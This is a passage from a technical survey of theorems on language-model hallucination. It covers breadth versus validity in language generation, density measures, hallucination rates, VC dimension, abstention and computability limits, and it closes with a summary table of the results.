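An algorithm that avoids invalid statements may leave out little of what is valid. In the number game with random examples, an algorithm can treat the lowest number seen so far as the bottom of its range. It then never makes an invalid statement, and after 1,000 examples the chance that the next one falls below its range is at most 1 in 1,001. With other lists of candidates, an algorithm may have to leave out more.

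Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. If the algorithm learns that −40 is valid and −41 is not, it can determine exactly where the language begins. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, full breadth without hallucination is possible for every countable list of languages. They suggest that post-training feedback can supply the invalid examples, since pretraining text does not label strings as invalid.

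### How much breadth, and how many errors

Full breadth is a strict demand, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured partial breadth. They list the strings of the true language $K$ in a fixed order, $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, and let $O$ be the set of valid strings the algorithm ever writes. The lower density of its output is

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1,\ldots,k_N\}|}{N}$$

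Density is the share of the language that the output covers in the long run or, if that share fluctuates, the lowest level it keeps returning to. If the language is the positive whole numbers and the algorithm writes only the even numbers, the density is 1/2. If it writes only the powers of two, it covers 20 of the first million numbers, and the density is zero.

The original winning algorithm can end up with a density of zero. It keeps a series of candidate languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. Since it can never verify that its current choice contains only valid strings, it keeps moving to smaller ones. Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that also makes only finitely many mistakes but always covers at least a fixed positive share of the language. Their later algorithm guarantees a density of 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it isn't allowed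 to repeat the opponent's examples, which can make up half of the language.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets the algorithm make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they are a limited share of its output. For example, an algorithm that makes mistakes at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making them, but it makes only 1,000 in the first million steps, and its long-run mistake rate is zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections of languages cannot be generated with finitely many mistakes but can be generated with a long-run mistake rate of zero. They also prove that for any higher rate, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible.

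Allowing more hallucination does not always allow more breadth. For one collection, an algorithm can avoid all but finitely many mistakes, yet no algorithm can guarantee a density above zero, however many mistakes it makes. The collections discussed here are all uncountable, meaning no numbered list could contain every language in them. Any collection of languages that computer programs can define is countable, and for those Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result guarantees generation with finitely many mistakes.

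The game does not let the algorithm decline to write a string. For a chatbot, abstaining would be another way to give up breadth.

### Other impossibility theorems

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that no method can guarantee a non-hallucinating model from a finite sample of training data alone, even if all the data are true and there are only two candidate models. A guarantee becomes possible if the method also assumes, correctly, that the facts belong to a family with finite VC dimension.

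The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which the family allows every combination of true and false. If the valid numbers are exactly those above some cutoff, the dimension is 1, because a lower number can't be valid when a higher one is not. For unrelated yes-or-no facts about strangers, the dimension has no limit, because each fact could be true or false whatever the others are. This agrees with the statistical theory of arbitrary facts, in which errors are avoidable when facts follow a pattern. The theorem applies to learning to generate valid text, so a model that always abstained would fall outside the theorem only by not doing that task.

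*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction whose outcome is the next token. When the parts hold conflicting knowledge, no mechanism can satisfy four requirements at once, including revealing all relevant knowledge and neither adding nor losing information. Separate theorems cover the case where the parts output probabilities and the case of a simplified one-block transformer, each under its own rule for how much a part contributes.

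A model can fail one of these requirements without stating a falsehood. For example, a model that abstains fails to reveal information it has, but its output contains nothing false. The result therefore concerns how a network combines information, and showing that hallucination is inevitable would require a further argument.

### A database that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system could avoid hallucinating entirely by using a correct database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, using a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

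Their own theorem, like Kalai and Vempala's, sets a minimum error rate only for calibrated models, so a model that never errs can't be calibrated on questions about arbitrary facts. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". The database and the calculator also avoid Das and Srivastava's result, because the database states no arbitrary facts outside its data and the calculator's new statements follow a rule.

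The system can do very little, however. It cannot summarise a document or answer a question worded differently from its entries. Its entries can also go out of date, so they would need constant correction to stay true.

A limit from computability theory applies again when a system must handle different wordings of the same problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning they handle every equivalent wording of a problem. If such a system always answers, it will be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. To be consistent and never wrong, it needs the ability to say "I don't know" and a rule for when to give up.

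Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that such a rule must sometimes give up too early. A formal theory of arithmetic can prove some statements, disprove others and leave the rest undecided. Suppose a program must answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, and may abstain on all the others. If it always finished, the statements it answered "yes" to would form a computable set containing every provable statement and no disprovable one, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists.

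A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, and it would eventually find one for any statement that the theory settles. On the remaining statements it would search forever. If it gives up after an hour, it never makes a false claim, as long as the theory is sound, but it abstains on some statements that a longer search would have settled. Developers can reduce these abstentions by allowing more time. In some areas of mathematics, such as whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every statement, though Imamura notes that this doesn't mean a real language model will.

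Most questions people ask chatbots are not about provability, and none of these theorems prevents a model from abstaining correctly on birthdays or book titles. The difficulty on such questions is knowing which stored answers are right. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors, which show that certainty does not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. A stricter certainty threshold would therefore remove correct answers along with the errors.

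If a model's stated confidence always matched its accuracy and it answered only when more than 99.9% confident, it could still make errors, though on average in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Only complete certainty would guarantee no errors, and a model that learns from fallible text can rarely justify complete certainty. Kalai and colleagues conclude on OpenAI's page that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. They are right about what is possible, but they do not show that a model could answer as many questions as current chatbots do without ever being wrong.

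### What the theorems establish

| What is proved | What counts as an error | Main assumptions | Effect of allowing abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model is wrong under some truth function | Any output other than the one correct answer | The truth can be any computable function, and the model learns only from examples | A model that never answers escapes |
| Errors can have a negligible total probability | Any unacceptable output | Acceptable answers, enough data, and the same distribution of questions in training and use | The memorising program states nothing false if its empty replies count as abstentions |
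| Avoiding all invalid strings rules out full breadth for most lists of languages | A string outside the true language | Only valid examples, and a class of models that includes next-token predictors | Abstaining gives up breadth |
| Base models err on arbitrary facts | A false answer | Close calibration, many possible wrong answers, and enough training examples | Abstaining more often than the training text does breaks calibration |
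| No program can answer every question that a formal theory of arithmetic settles without error | A wrong "yes" or "no" | The program always finishes | The proof already allows it, and the program has to leave some settled questions unanswered |
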